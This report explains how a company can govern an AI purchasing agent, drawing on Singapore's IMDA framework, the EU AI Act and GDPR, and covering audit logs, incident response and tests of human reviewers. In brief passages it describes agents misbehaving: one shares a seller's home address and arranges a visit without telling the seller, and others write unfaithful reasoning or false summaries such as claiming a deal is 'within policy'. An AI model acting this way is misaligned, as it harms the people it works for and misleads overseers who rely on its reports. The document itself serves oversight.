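Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA issued version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

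The framework lists entering into a contract among actions a company can't easily reverse. It recommends human approval before irreversible actions and before any that may create liability. Under a strict reading, a person would have to approve all 4,000 of the manufacturer's agreements. But IMDA accepts that constant oversight is impractical at scale, and it suggests, as an example, requiring approval for purchases above a set amount. Letting the agent place small reorders on a fixed template is probably consistent with that advice. If no approver is available, IMDA recommends that the system refuse the action.

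One case study shows how a company can sort its agent's work. Dayos, a software company, scored each type of internal IT request on how much harm an error would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The results were:

- The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
- It diagnoses another 30% and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve.
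- It does not touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

The scoring method should work for contracts, but the percentages probably won't apply. Dayos can reverse everything in its automatic group, such as a password reset, while a supplier may hold the manufacturer to even a small order. The case studies also come from the companies themselves.

On 14 October IMDA published a guide to testing agents. Its four steps are to identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and then keep monitoring and retesting. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that the guide emphasises an agent's actions throughout a task rather than only its final output. IMDA's chief executive gave the example of an agent that, while handling a marketplace sale, shared the seller's home address with a buyer and arranged a visit without telling the seller. A reviewer who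 checked only the price and the goods could have approved that sale.

Singapore has also accredited five firms to test AI applications, each for a year and for specific skills. A company hiring one of these firms should ask whether its accreditation covers agents that negotiate. Tan (2026), in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, reports a minister as saying that current regulations apply to agents and that the government is reviewing how to strengthen them.

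### The EU AI Act and data protection

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its strictest duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

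These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law.

Many purchasing agents that deal only with other businesses will fall outside the high-risk class, because buying goods from a company is not a listed use. Since the class depends on the use and not the contract's value, an agent that selects freelance workers for $200 jobs may be covered even though one that buys $5 million of steel may not be. An agent that checks a sole trader's creditworthiness could also be covered. The manufacturer can still use Article 26 as a checklist. Its reviewers have the competence the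 article calls for, but they arguably lacked the authority until the company changed their reporting lines.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement if they have a legal or similarly serious effect on an individual. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with that person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

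A limited company has no rights under Article 22, so rejecting the box supplier automatically is lawful, but rejecting a self-employed designer that way might not be. Having an employee click "confirm" is a weak defence, because European data-protection regulators expect the employee to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. An agent's supplier ranking might also count as an automated decision if it covers individuals and the buyer always picks the top-ranked supplier.

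| Rules | Binding? | Date | The manufacturer's box agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | No | Version 1.5, May 2026 | Useful guidance |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably outside |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Since May 2018 | Outside, unless it decides about individuals |

### When neither company sees the whole exchange

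All these rules depend on a company being able to inspect its own agent, which is less useful when the supplier also uses an agent. Suppose the manufacturer's agent writes, "We expect to need 40,000 boxes next year." The supplier's agent records a promise to buy 40,000 and replies, "Confirmed." The manufacturer's log shows a forecast and the supplier's shows an order, so neither company would notice a fault in its own records until the manufacturer stopped buying at 25,000.

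*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, sorts such cases by how much control the companies share. In the simplest case, one company runs every agent and can change any of them. In the second, several companies accept common rules, such as those of a marketplace or a framework agreement. In the third, an agent deals with strangers on the open internet, and nobody is in charge of the whole exchange.

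For the manufacturer, the practical lesson is to check what it can still control alone. It can limit its own agent and refuse an unclear deal. It can't inspect the supplier agent's instructions or stop that agent, so it needs the supplier's agreement on those matters. The two companies could agree in their framework contract to:

- use the same reference number for each deal
- have both sides confirm a single statement of the terms before the first delivery
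- keep their negotiation logs for the same period and exchange the relevant parts in a dispute
- name a person on each side who can stop that side's agent

The shared statement of terms would have revealed the misunderstanding about 40,000 boxes. It would not help with unknown suppliers, so the agent should either use a fixed template with them or refer them to the packaging buyer.

Companies also need a way to check whom an agent works for. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is developing a system that would verify an agent's identity and authority before a financial transaction goes through and keep a record for auditors. The government has not decided whether the country needs a national registry of agents, according to AsiaOne.

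The Australian framework is more useful for identifying possible problems than for showing how often they occur, because much of it covers problems that may arise in the future. Consultations with companies in mid-2026 had not yet found any that deliberately connected agents across several business functions. Most agents that dealt with outsiders had narrow tasks and strict controls.

### What the log must hold

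A log is complete if someone who had no part in a deal can use it to work out what happened. For the exclusive box deal, that person would need to answer these questions:

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted, and for whom? | The agent's identity, its model version and the person it acted for |
| What could it agree to? | The mandate, instructions and software limits in force that day, and who approved them |
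| What did the two sides tell each other? | Every message on every channel, with times |
| What information did the agent use? | The stock figures, quotes and documents, including copies of any online terms |
| What did the software stop? | Every check, including blocked and altered offers |
| What did the reviewer do? | The documents she opened, her decision and her reason |
| What did the company accept? | The final text and the message that accepted it |
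| What happened next? | Deliveries, payments, complaints and later changes |

A link to the supplier's portal is not enough, because the supplier can change the page. The log should also keep failed negotiations, which may show that the agent tried something the software happened to block. IMDA recommends making such records impossible to delete. At the manufacturer, neither the agent nor the packaging buyer should have permission to edit them.

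The log should include the agent's written reasoning, but investigators should treat it only as a clue. IMDA warns that it may not faithfully explain why the agent acted. If the agent wrote that exclusivity was "within policy", the investigator should check the policy.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs in Article 26 is too short for most contracts. In England, a company usually has six years to sue for breach, so the manufacturer may need the record of a three-year contract for nine years. Under data-protection law, it should not keep personal details longer than it needs them, so it can remove home addresses and other irrelevant facts much earlier. The supplier's lawyers may obtain the log in a lawsuit, so the manufacturer should keep confidential legal advice in a separate file.

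The auditor can test the log by picking five deals each quarter and asking a colleague from another department to answer the eight questions. Discovering that records are missing costs much less this way than during a dispute.

### After a bad deal

Suppose a reviewer discovers the exclusive box deal three weeks after the agent accepted it. The manufacturer should take five steps, starting with the first two on the same day:

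1. **Stop the agent.** The stop holder halts every negotiation under the same mandate and withdraws the open offers. The auditor copies the log before anyone changes a setting.
2. **Notify the supplier.** The reviewer rejects the exclusivity in writing before the warehouse accepts another delivery.
3. **Correct the deal or perform it.** The head of legal compares the cost of keeping the promise with the cost of escaping it.
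4. **Find similar deals.** The auditor searches everything the agent agreed under the same mandate or model version.
5. **Change the mandate.** The agent restarts only after it refuses the same offer in a test.

If the agent is stopped just as the box stock falls to the reorder level, the reserve covers a delay of only half a week, so someone has to order by hand quickly. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do a process that an agent has taken over. The packaging buyer should therefore place a few orders himself each year.

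Honoring a bad deal is sometimes the cheapest option. Keeping the exclusivity promise would cost the manufacturer about $12,000, so if the supplier will release it from the promise for $3,000, the manufacturer should pay. Suppose instead that the supplier refuses, and that a lawsuit would cost the manufacturer $15,000 in fees it couldn't recover, with a 40% chance of winning. The expected cost of the lawsuit is $15,000 + 0.6 × $12,000 = $22,200, which is more than $12,000, so the manufacturer should buy the boxes as promised.

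Because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes, the search for similar deals has to be thorough. Searching only for the word "exclusive" would miss clauses that use phrases like "all packaging requirements" or "first refusal". A language model can look for clauses with the same effect, and a person should then read a random sample of the contracts it did not flag. If the reviewer reads 60 and finds no such clause, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the unflagged contracts contain one, which could still be almost 50 out of 1,000.

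Some mistakes must be reported by a legal deadline. If the agent discloses personal data, the GDPR generally requires the company to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The stop holder should therefore call the compliance reviewer before trying to work out what went wrong.

### Testing reviewers with planted deals

The manufacturer assumes that its reviewers catch 60% of harmful terms. It can test this by adding deals that contain known harmful terms to their queue, much as Anthropic placed a dangerous command among ordinary ones in its test.

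The auditor takes 20 real drafts, puts one fault in each and adds them to the reviewers' work over several months. A second lawyer confirms beforehand that a careful reviewer should object to each fault. The software marks the drafts as tests, hides the mark from the reviewers and blocks the drafts from reaching a supplier even if a reviewer approves them. The reviewers know that the company runs such tests but not when. A fault counts as caught only if the reviewer objects to that fault, since she might send the draft back over something trivial instead.

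Suppose the results look like this:

| Planted fault | Drafts | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Damages cap below the playbook minimum | 5 | 4 |
| Exclusivity under another name | 5 | 4 |
| False claim in the agent's summary | 5 | 3 |
| No remedy for late delivery | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

The detection rate is 12 ÷ 20 = 60%, but with only 20 drafts, the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If the reviewers' true rate were 36%, they would catch 12 or more in only about one in 40 such tests, and if it were 81%, they would catch 12 or fewer about as rarely.

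The company can make a decision even with an interval this wide. Reviewing a mid-sized contract pays for itself if reviewers catch more than 30% of harmful terms, and the whole interval is above 30%. If they had caught 9 of 20, the interval would have run from about 23% to 68%, and the company could not have been sure that the reviews were worth their cost.

The range is too wide to show small improvements. If the reviewers catch 15 next time, training may have helped or they may have been lucky. Twenty planted deals take about 15 hours to review, so the manufacturer could run the test every quarter, which would take about 60 hours a year. If the reviewers kept catching deals at the same rate, they would catch 48 of 80 over the year, and the range would narrow to about 48% to 71%.

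The results for each fault are tentative because each row covers only five drafts. But reviewers caught the missing remedy in only one of five, which is a good reason to plant more omissions in the next test and to add a late-delivery check to the software.

The auditor should also plant 20 sound drafts and count how many the reviewer refuses or changes unnecessarily, because a reviewer who refused every deal would otherwise score 100%.

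The test probably overstates how well reviewers do. The auditor can plant only faults that someone has thought of, and reviewers who expect a test may read more carefully. All faults count equally in the detection rate, although an uncapped indemnity could cost far more than a late delivery. If the company pays bonuses on the results, reviewers will learn to look for planted drafts. The manufacturer should use the test to improve the process and keep individual scores out of appraisals.

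### Why common measures mislead

Planted deals take work to prepare, so companies will be tempted to rely on numbers their software already collects. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. It warns that a low override rate may mean people are approving without thinking, and that a short response time may mean fatigue or automation bias. Either result can also occur when people are reviewing properly.

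The approval rate does not measure how well a reviewer catches harmful terms. Suppose two reviewers each see 600 deals, 18 of which contain a harmful term. If the first refuses exactly those 18 and the second refuses 18 at random, both approve 97% of the deals, but the second catches only about 0.5 harmful deals on average.

**Time per review** is also a poor measure of care. An average of 45 minutes could mean that reviewers spent 45 minutes on every deal, or 5 minutes on half of them and 85 on the rest. The second pattern might be careless, or reviewers might sensibly be spending less time on reorders than on exclusive contracts. Good software can shorten a careful review, and leaving a file open during a break can make a careless one look thorough.

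The **override rate** can even rise while the reviewer catches a smaller share of the agent's bad advice. Suppose the agent gives bad advice on 5 of every 100 deals, and the reviewer overrides 4 of those. The vendor then installs a worse model that gives bad advice on 20 of every 100 deals, and she overrides 8 of those. The share of bad advice she catches has fallen from 80% to 40%, but she seems more careful because her override rate has doubled from 4% to 8%.

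These measures are still useful for deciding when to look further. If approvals rise and review times fall in the same month, the auditor should reread some of the approved deals and check whether the reviewer opened the documents. The quarterly page for the board should show the three measures alongside the share of planted deals that reviewers caught, the share of sound drafts they refused, and the date the agent's model last changed.
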